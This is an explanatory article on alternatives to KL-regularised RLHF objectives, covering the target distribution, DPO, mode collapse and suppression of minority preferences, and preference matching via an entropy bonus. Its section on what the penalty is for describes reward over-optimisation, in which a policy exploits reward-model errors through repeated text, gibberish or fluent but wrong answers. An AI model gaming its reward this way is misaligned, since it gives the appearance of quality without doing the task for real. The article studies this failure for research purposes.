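# Alternatives to KL-regularised reinforcement learning objectives for aligning language models

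## The standard objective: reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models to give responses that people judge to be good. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and asks people to choose between pairs of its responses. The developer then trains a second model to predict those choices by scoring each response, and adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. During this adjustment, most developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and its starting point, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

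Reward minus a KL penalty is maximised by a single distribution over responses, called the target distribution, which a perfectly trained model would have. An alternative objective can change this target or change only how training approaches it. Either change may be a small edit to the same formula, so it can take a little algebra to tell them apart.

### A language model as a probability distribution

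A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a sentence in which "funky" becomes two tokens, "fun" and "ky". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_L,

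π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning means the model being trained. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Programs work with the sums because the products are tiny. For example, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ if each token has probability one half. There are also too many possible responses for any computer to list.

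The base model, or reference policy π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Many developers use "base" only for a model that has just been pretrained on raw text, but in RLHF the reference has usually also been instruction-tuned so that it already answers questions in the expected format.

### From pairwise choices to a reward

People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give either one a mark. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and it wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the two strengths added together. Writing the strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

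P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

To build a reward model, a developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y). For each labelled pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which falls as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. When labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite reward gap, which reflects both which response the majority chose and how large that majority was. If 60% of labellers choose tea over coffee, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

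The Plackett–Luce model generalises the Bradley–Terry model from two options to any number. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, a person choosing among all possible responses picks y with probability e^(r(x,y)) divided by the sum of e^r over every response.

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace the reward model, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The scores contain no information about how people's preferences differ, which limits what any objective can do with them.

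Xiao and colleagues illustrate their setting with a request to suggest a drink, to which the replies are coffee and tea. Most of the theory can be worked through by hand using a slightly larger version with invented numbers, in which the prompt is "Suggest a drink" and there are only three possible responses.

| Response | Base-model probability | e^r | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.89 | 4 | 1.39 |
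| Tea | 0.10 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 2 | 0.69 |

People choose tea over coffee 60% of the time, since 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, while the base model answers "coffee" nearly nine times in ten. The last row implies that people choose gibberish over tea one time in four, which no real group would do. A reward model could easily give gibberish such a score, because labellers compare responses that a working language model wrote, and the reward model extrapolates when it scores a string unlike any of them.

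### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three averages over responses drawn from the policy describe how the policy spreads its probability and how that spread compares with the base model's. From here on, the notation omits the prompt x, and logarithms are natural.

- Entropy, H(π), is the average of −log π(y). It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and rises as the policy spreads out, so it serves as a measure of diversity.
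- Cross-entropy to the base model is the average of −log π_ref(y). It is low when the policy writes text that the base model could easily have written.
- KL divergence from the base model, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the third quantity follows from the other two:

KL(π‖π_ref) = cross-entropy to the base model − entropy

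A policy that answers "coffee" 40% of the time and "tea" 60%, in line with people's choices between the two, has an entropy of 0.67 and a cross-entropy to the base model of 1.43, so its KL is 0.76. A policy that always answers "coffee" has zero entropy and a cross-entropy of −ln 0.89, so its KL is only 0.12. The policy with no variety is therefore much closer to the base model by this measure.

The order of the arguments matters. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the policy's own responses, so responses the policy never produces add nothing to the penalty. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the base model's responses, and it is infinite for the policy that always answers coffee, because that policy gives zero probability to tea, which the base model produces one time in ten. Researchers call the divergence the reverse KL when it averages over the trained policy, and the forward KL when it averages over the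 other distribution.

### The objective and its optimum

The standard objective, for each prompt, is to choose the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's responses and β is a positive number that the developer sets. A large β holds the policy near the base model, and a small one lets it chase reward. Splitting the KL into its two parts gives E[r] + β·H(π) − β·(cross-entropy to the base model). One coefficient thus does two jobs: it pays the policy for variety, and at the same rate it charges the policy for text that is unlikely under the base model.

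Finding the best policy takes four steps, which follow Lambert's derivation with the signs rearranged. First, put both terms under one average:

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Next, take −β outside and write r/β as the logarithm of e^(r/β), so that everything sits in a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, but its values need not add up to one. Let Z be their sum over all responses, known as the partition function, and divide by it:

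π_target(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Finally, substitute. The denominator equals Z · π_target(y), and log Z does not depend on the policy, so it comes out of the average:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_target)

The first term is a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. J therefore has a maximum of β·log Z, reached only when π = π_target. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target.

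The target is the base model's distribution with each response reweighted by e^(r/β). Its behaviour is easiest to see in the ratio of two responses, where Z cancels:

π_target(a)/π_target(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The target's odds between two responses depend on the base model's odds and the reward gap, with β setting their relative weight. If two responses earn equal reward, the target keeps the base model's odds between them for any β. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the target, so it does not matter that Bradley–Terry determines rewards only up to an additive constant. The target approaches the base model as β grows and concentrates on the highest-scoring response as β shrinks towards zero. Xiao and colleagues prove that plain reward maximisation also ends up at that response.

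*Beyond Normalization* (2026) calls Z intractable for real text because it sums over every possible output to a prompt. Training doesn't need Z, since log Z is a constant and has no gradient. A developer samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and runs the base model over the same tokens. Subtracting the base model's log-probability from the policy's and averaging the differences gives an estimate of the KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues warn in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that some common implementations of this estimate give the wrong gradient for the stated objective. The formula for the target policy assumes a policy flexible enough to represent it and an optimiser that finds the exact maximum. Real runs stop earlier, so the trained model has moved towards the target without reaching it.

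### Two places where a divergence enters

KL divergence has two roles here. KL(π‖π_ref) is a penalty that forms part of the developer's specification of what they want. KL(π‖π_target) measures how far the policy is from the full objective's target distribution. Both are reverse KLs, with the policy as the first argument, and papers often call either one "the KL", but changing one has very different effects from changing the other.

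If a developer replaces the KL penalty with another measure of closeness to the base model, the derivation above no longer holds, and the optimum is in general a different distribution. If the developer instead keeps the target but minimises the forward KL(π_target‖π) rather than the reverse, the optimal policy is still π_target, with a divergence of zero. This changes only the path to the optimum and how the policy approximates a target it cannot match exactly. According to Lambert, reverse KL tends to concentrate a policy on some of the target's peaks, while forward KL tends to spread it over all of them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a forward-KL method, because its loss equals the forward KL from the distribution of the training examples plus a constant.

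Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, has the same KL-regularised objective but trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Solving for the reward in the formula for π_target gives r(y) = β·log(π_target(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the log Z terms cancel and a developer can fit the policy directly to labelled pairs. Training needs no sampling and does not resemble reinforcement learning.

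For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by minimising a weighted sum of reverse KLs, from the merged model to each specialist, on text that the merged model generated. The KL terms in this loss pull the model towards the specialists, and there is no reward or penalty against a base model. If the weights sum to one, the exact minimum is the normalised weighted geometric mean of the specialists' distributions. This merging step replaced a final stage of mixed reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's earlier pipeline.

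### What the penalty is for

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and reinforcement learning is good at finding its errors. Lambert calls the result over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has really improved at earning the score, but the score does not quite measure quality. The symptoms he lists include repeated text, a sudden change of language, strings of special characters, and fluent mathematical reasoning that reaches an extremely wrong answer.

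In a 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

The penalty works against this because the oddest exploits are also the least likely texts. In the drink example, a policy that always wrote nonsense would have a KL of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, from the base model, compared with 0.12 for a policy that always answered "coffee". A reward model would have to overrate nonsense by a wide margin to make up the difference. The penalty gives weak protection against exploits that the base model is likely to write. Long, confident and unhelpful answers are fluent, for example, and Lambert lists them among the common results of over-optimisation.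 He thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem.

Shah and colleagues argue that, besides limiting over-optimisation, the KL penalty helps prevent language drift, in which the text gradually stops reading like natural language, and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities from earlier training. Engineers also monitor the KL during training, where a sudden, very large value often means a bug or a broken model. They call the amount of divergence they allow the "KL budget".

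### How developers use it in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still penalise KL from a reference policy as of 2026. In RLVR, the training behind models that reason at length before they answer, the penalty coefficient is often very small, and many recipes omit the term.

The common small value for the KL coefficient is 0.001. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for DeepSeek-R1, the open model that popularised this kind of training in early 2025, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives it as the default in verl, a popular training framework. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 0.001 on tasks with checkable answers and no KL term on the rest in its main results. Some papers still use larger values. For example, *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review,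 sets the coefficient to 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

These figures are hard to compare because only the ratio r/β enters the target, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Several of the recipes also use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Its original form also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which rescales the reward by a different amount for each prompt.

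Developers give different reasons for dropping the KL penalty. Lambert says that reasoning runs grew longer while their rewards became harder to exploit, so the penalty hindered training more and provided less protection. He names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained without it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the standard objective in full but sets β to zero, following recent practice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not fit together in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

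*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, also drops the KL term, and its developers saw neither over-optimisation nor instability. But when they extended the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of loss, but there was no matching run with the penalty to show whether it would have helped.

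Training without the KL penalty may be safer than it sounds, because reinforcement learning seems to keep a model near its starting point by itself. Lambert cites a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, who trained models to navigate city streets with absolute directions (north, east) and tested them with relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from text it already produces, which Lambert considers a form of regularisation.

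Other evidence suggests that a KL term can stabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task and was rarely positive, with errors rising over the course of training. The baseline that worked used a KL coefficient of 0.04. However, that penalty was measured against a recent snapshot of the policy, because the models were trained from scratch and had no base model to stay near. A moving reference restrains each update but does not limit how far the policy moves overall, so the result supports the KL term as a stabiliser but provides little evidence about the value of staying close to a base model. Shah and colleagues likewise find that KL regularisation can steady training when the samples come from an out-of-date copy of the policy.

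Huang and colleagues tested different penalty strengths most directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without a penalty until just before its validation scores began to fall. They then resumed training from that checkpoint with several values of β, using the checkpoint as the reference. On the AIME 2024 competition, with 32 sampled answers to each question, coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. Their reward was a correctness check, so a faulty reward model cannot explain the drop. They attribute it to the one-sidedness of reverse KL. Raising β cut the reverse KL sharply and the forward KL far less, as one would expect if the policy was losing some of the reference's ways of solving problems. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance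 deteriorated rapidly.

A KL coefficient β of 0.001 implies a different target policy from a coefficient of zero. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.001, the target multiplies the base model's odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e^1000. Wrong responses therefore have almost no probability, while correct ones keep the same relative proportions as in the base model. With β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that has memorised a single solution, so the objective has no unique target. The optimiser, the starting point and chance then determine which of these policies a run reaches.

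## How the KL penalty suppresses minority answers

If 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, a model that mirrored their preferences would choose tea over coffee 60% of the time. Its log-odds between two answers would equal the reward gap, r₁ − r₂. The standard objective's target usually has different log-odds, as the logarithm of its ratio formula shows:

log(π_target(y₁)/π_target(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

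The first term measures how strongly the base model favours one answer over the other. The second is the reward gap, magnified whenever β is below 1. Their sum equals the reward gap if the base model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1. Otherwise, it does so only if the two distortions happen to cancel. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this identity to argue that under common settings, the objective's optimal distribution is concentrated on one kind of good answer, a failure known as mode collapse.

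### The base model's leaning

At β = 1, the target's odds between two answers are the base model's odds multiplied by the odds that people's preferences imply. In the drink example, the base model favours coffee over tea by 8.9 to 1, and people favour tea by 1.5 to 1, so the target favours coffee by 5.9 to 1. A perfectly trained model would therefore choose coffee over tea 86% of the time, even though most people prefer tea.

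The reward in this example is exactly right, and Xiao and colleagues stress that the bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Earlier explanations attributed the bias to using a single reward for people who disagree, or to reward models overfitted to too little data. Better data would not remove this bias. Xiao and colleagues think that stopping training early can reduce it but not eliminate it, because the target itself is biased. In the drink example, stopping early would not reduce it, since the model would end up between the target's 86% coffee and the base model's 90%.

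Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, so does the target, however much people like the answer. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, so in practice the effect depends on how lopsided their probabilities are. To measure this, they generated two random responses to each prompt and calculated the first one's share of the pair's combined probability. For both models they tested, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the shares clustered near 0 and 1. The reward model's preferences over the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

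Xiao and colleagues say the exact cause is unclear but suspect response length. Because token probabilities multiply, longer responses are usually far less likely. If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely, so the longer response needs a reward advantage of 6.9β to become equally likely.

This finding is about individual texts, but a minority answer is usually an opinion that many texts could express. The probability that a model recommends tea is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that recommend it. Two of those responses can easily differ in probability by a factor of a thousand without any minority opinion being suppressed. The clustering near 0 and 1 therefore shows that the base-model term is large for particular strings, but it doesn't measure how strongly the base model favours one opinion over another.

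The log-ratio argument carries over to opinions in a weaker form. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) considers a prompt where every response expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than every response expressing the opposing view. The target's odds in favour of the first view are then at least e^(Δ/β) times the base model's odds. Response length affects this comparison only through the base model's total probability for each view.

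### How a small β magnifies small preferences

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the second distortion in terms of votes. Suppose a share p of raters prefers one of two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model e^r is proportional to p, so e^(r/β) is proportional to p^(1/β), and

π_target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Reported values of β usually range from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises people's preference odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. Suppose the base model finds two answers equally likely and raters split 80:20 between them. At β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the majority answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. At the same β, a 60:40 split becomes 98:2.

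One of their examples is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With equal base-model probabilities and β = 0.1, the target distribution would give a higher minimum wage a probability of 99.996%.

Reasoning models are often trained with a much smaller β. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times more likely than a rival that was equally likely under the base model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a majority of only 52.5%. They add that an objective with an entropy bonus and no base model would sharpen preferences just as much at the same coefficient. This distortion therefore comes from the size of β, unlike the first,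 which comes from the base model.

The two distortions can pull in opposite directions. In the drink example, the base model leans towards coffee while a small β favours tea.

| β | Target's odds, tea to coffee | Tea's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 0.157 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | nearly 100% |

A β of 0.157 happens to reproduce people's actual preferences for this prompt. A prompt with a different reward gap or base-model leaning would need a different value, but developers normally set one β for a whole training run. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the β at which two answers become equally likely by dividing the reward gap by the gap in base-model log-probability. They checked this formula in a small simulation with two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but a lower base-model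 probability. According to the formula, the more likely answer should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in the trained policy it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

These calculations assume that the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of 1.39 means an 80:20 split. Learned rewards are often on a different scale, and many training pipelines rescale them again. Xiao and colleagues point out that β can then serve as a correction, because r/β may be closer to the true reward than r is. A β of 0.1 therefore does not always mean that the target raises people's real preferences to the tenth power.

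Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of β in training with questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, where the two answers reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. They trained Llama-3.1 towards one end with values of β from 0.2 down to 0.001, and GPT-4.1 mini with DPO over a higher range of β. For both models, after the same number of training steps, a weaker penalty left the model less able to give the opposing answer even when the prompt asked for it. When a model failed to give that answer, it usually could not identify which answer fitted the opposing view either.

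This loss is worse for users than a one-sided default, which they could override by asking, but it may be repairable. A version of Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on fixed answers lost nearly all of this ability, and a little extra training in matching answers to views restored it to over 90% on new questions, while the model largely kept its default. The labels in the main experiments always favoured the same side, so these results show how a one-sided reward spreads but not what happens to a genuine 60:40 split.

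### Equally good answers

The odds between equally rewarded answers, such as the correct answers in RLVR, stay the same as in the base model at every β. In another simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the base model favoured one of two equally rewarded answers by a factor of 15, and so did the trained policy. They rule out poor exploration as the cause, because a small change to the reward was enough to produce a policy that favoured both answers equally.

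"Suppression" is a strong word for this case. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, by a rare method 2% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. As β shrinks, the target approaches 94% for the common method and 6% for the rare one. The rare method becomes about three times as likely as before, but the common method is still 15 times as likely as the rare one. This imbalance doesn't matter to a developer who only wants correct answers, but it is a drawback for anyone who samples many solutions to find different ones, or who wants training to discover unusual methods.

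### How often the base model's leaning prevails

The log-ratio formula also implies that the target favours the response a labeller rejected when the base model's log-odds against the chosen response exceed the reward gap divided by β. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of preference pairs with β = 0.1. The log-odds equalled or exceeded the reward gap divided by β for 45.5% of the pairs.

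Yang and colleagues found that the formula favours the rejected text in 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset. This figure does not measure how often aligned models give the worse answer, and the dataset's labels come from a reward model called ArmoRM rather than from people. The reward term, after division by β, averaged only 0.20, while the base model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the log-odds almost entirely determined which text the formula favoured. Chance would also give a result near one half. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would greatly lower the count without changing which text in a pair has the higher reward. The count therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of units and on the large differences in probability between long texts.

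They also deliberately worsened the base model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The fraction of conflicting pairs rose from 45.5% to 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0% respectively. A worse base model leads to more conflicts, but most of the original 45.5% seems to come from the spread of the base model's log-odds.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only when no such conflicts exist. Their argument treats each label as certain, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds of the chosen response rise without limit. But if labellers disagree in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the average DPO loss is lowest at π_target, even for pairs where π_target favours the response that most people reject. DPO and RLHF are therefore still equivalent under the assumptions of the original derivation, and DPO has the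 same bias towards the base model as RLHF.

### The base model as a useful prior

The same term that favours coffee also makes gibberish unlikely. With β = 1, removing it would raise the probability of nonsense in the drink example from 0.5% to 17%. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for the language model OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each token is under a model, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. High perplexity generally goes with poor text.

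The base model's probabilities are good evidence about which strings are English, so it makes sense to keep the model somewhere in the objective. They are much weaker evidence about which of two sensible answers a user wants, because the odds between "coffee" and "tea" partly reflect how often each word follows similar requests in the training data. The KL penalty gives both kinds of evidence the same weight, and several of the alternatives are designed to separate them.

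### Disagreement as noise

A second defence of the standard objective is that some minority answers are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree with each other 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Sharpening then acts like a majority vote. If 80% of labellers answer a factual question correctly and 20% misread it, a model that answers correctly 99.9999% of the time is better than one that copies the labellers' error rate. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise is one reason their own method, which can restore the proportions of people's answers, performed worse when they pushed it far in that direction.

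A reward model fits the same reward gap of 1.39 to an 80:20 split whether the minority has made a mistake or has different tastes, so an objective that depends only on the reward and the base model cannot treat the two cases differently. Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer supply the missing information by specifying what mix of views the model should express on certain questions. A second KL term penalises departures from that mix. In theory, this changes how often each view appears without changing the distribution of responses within each view. In two preliminary experiments, the mix on one cultural dimension moved closer to its target while training still raised the reward on another.

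### Measured losses, and where they come from

Researchers had measured a loss of diversity before most of this theory appeared. A 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), found that RLHF makes a model's responses more alike, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar loss in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, comparing its base and instruction-tuned versions on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ten answers from the base model fell into 9.26 clusters on average, and ten from the tuned model into 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into a single cluster for 28.5% of the questions, against 1% for the base model. The clusters depend on shared word pairs, so two phrasings of one claim may count as different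 answers. The comparison also covers all of the tuning at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

Karouzos and colleagues studied the training stages separately using Olmo 3, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. The "Think" models reason at length before answering, the "Instruct" models answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

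| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward or KL penalty, accounts for the largest losses. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty either. Only the DPO stage has π_target as its optimum, and it removed 23 points from the Instruct models and 4 from the Think models, which had little diversity left by then. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning without a penalty reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base model's diversity.

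These results support the objection that collapse can have causes other than the KL-regularised optimum. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the collapse as built into the objective, whatever algorithm optimises it. That claim is sound for the optimum under the settings it covers, but real training may not reach the optimum, and much of the diversity may be gone before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss mainly to narrow training data, since the Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Those two models had already been through post-training, so an earlier round of reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 language models, cites other researchers who found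 that answers from Olmo 3 and the related Tülu 3 models were already converging after supervised fine-tuning, and who argue that fine-tuning amplifies a tendency already present in the base model.

Some of the lost diversity was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues kept only correct outputs, 57–64% of the drop remained on mathematics, less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 83% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions. No such filter exists for questions of opinion. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think models lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Embedding distances cannot show which views disappeared, and they can make different answers look alike. *The One-Word Census* cites a re-examination of an earlier study of 26,000 open-ended questions. The re-examination found that 20–32% of pairs of different answers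 were close enough to count as similar. Some convergence remained after the researchers corrected for this.

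## Preference matching: replacing the KL penalty with entropy

The KL term causes both distortions: it carries over the base model's leaning, and a small β magnifies differences in reward. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for another term to put in its place. They wanted an objective whose optimum gives each response the probability that the Plackett–Luce model assigns to it:

π_PM(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′)

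The sum runs over every possible response y′. They call a policy with this property preference matching. It chooses between two responses with odds e^(r₁ − r₂), the same odds with which people choose between them. In the drink example, e^r is 4 for coffee, 6 for tea and 2 for nonsense, so the preference-matching policy answers "coffee" 33% of the time, "tea" 50% and nonsense 17%. When it names a drink, it names tea 60% of the time, which is how often people choose tea over coffee.

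Xiao and colleagues illustrate why proportions matter with a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers' preferences split 90:10 or 20:80, so advice from a model that distorts the split could cost the chain money. The paper dates from May 2024. According to Penn DBEI, the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department, it has since appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

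### Deriving the entropy bonus

Xiao and colleagues start from an objective with an unknown function R, a bonus or penalty that depends only on the response's probability:

maximise E[r(y) + R(π(y))]

Like the derivation of the standard target, they assume that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses and that training finds the global optimum.

Suppose a prompt has k possible responses, with rewards r₁ to r_k and probabilities π₁ to π_k. The probabilities must add up to one. The Lagrangian combines the objective with this constraint:

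L = Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)) + λ(Σ π_i − 1)

Here λ is a number to solve for. At the optimum, the derivative of L with respect to each π_i is zero:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0

The next step is to require that the preference-matching policy satisfy this equation. Taking the logarithm of its definition gives r_i = log π_i + c, where c is the logarithm of Σ e^r and is the same for every response. Substituting for r_i and collecting the constants into c′ gives

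R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + c′

R has to work for any set of preferences, so π can take any value between 0 and 1. Differentiating both sides removes c′:

πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π·R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives every solution:

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum. The average of C₁ is C₁ for any policy. In the average of C₂/π, each response contributes π · C₂/π = C₂, so the total is k·C₂, which does not depend on the policy either. A developer can still use C₁ to steady training, for instance by subtracting the average reward. What remains is the average of −log π(y), which is the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1:

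J_PM(π) = E[r(y)] + H(π)

The derivation rules out every other bonus of this form. To prove that this one works, Xiao and colleagues rearrange it in the same way as the standard objective:

J_PM(π) = log Σ e^r − KL(π‖π_PM)

The first term is a constant, so the only maximum is at π_PM. Preference matching therefore changes the target distribution, but developers can still reach it with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

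A KL penalty depends on the response as well as on its probability, because it uses the base model's probability for that response. Xiao and colleagues extend the proof to such terms. The only new solutions let C₂ vary between responses while its average remains constant. The KL penalty fits this form only if β is 1 and the base model gives all k responses equal probability. In that case the KL is log k − H(π), so the standard objective and the preference matching objective differ only by a constant.

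### The weight on entropy, and other models of choice

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, also adds entropy to the reward, but the developer tunes its weight, η, for performance. The target is then proportional to e^(r/η), which preserves preferences only when η = 1. A smaller η sharpens them, as a small β does, and a larger η flattens them, so η = 10 turns a 60:40 preference into 51:49.

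Xiao and colleagues describe their objective as free of tuning for this reason, but that holds only for rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. In experiments, they divide the learned reward by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, which has the same effect on the optimum as changing the weight on entropy. A tuning parameter therefore remains, although a developer can check it by comparing the reward model's predicted vote shares with the real ones on new comparisons.

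The Plackett–Luce model gives each response a weight of e^r, but some other increasing function g(r) might describe people's choices better. For this case, Xiao and colleagues derive the regulariser −g⁻¹(π) + G(g⁻¹(π))/π, plus the same two constant terms, where G is the integral of g. When g(r) = e^r, it reduces to −log π plus constants. However, the proof assumes that r and g⁻¹(π) differ only by a constant. This is true for an exponential g, but for other functions it is generally true only if the weights already add up to one. For example, if g(r) = r and two responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the choice model predicts a 75:25 split, but the regulariser's optimum is 80:20. A simpler way to match the choice model is to train on the reward log g(r) and keep the ordinary entropy bonus, since e^(log g(r)) = g(r).

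### What happened on real text

Xiao and colleagues found that OPT-1.3B's perplexity on 12,500 test samples rose from 7.24 with the KL penalty to 2,343.56 with preference matching. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose only from 5.48 to 7.15.

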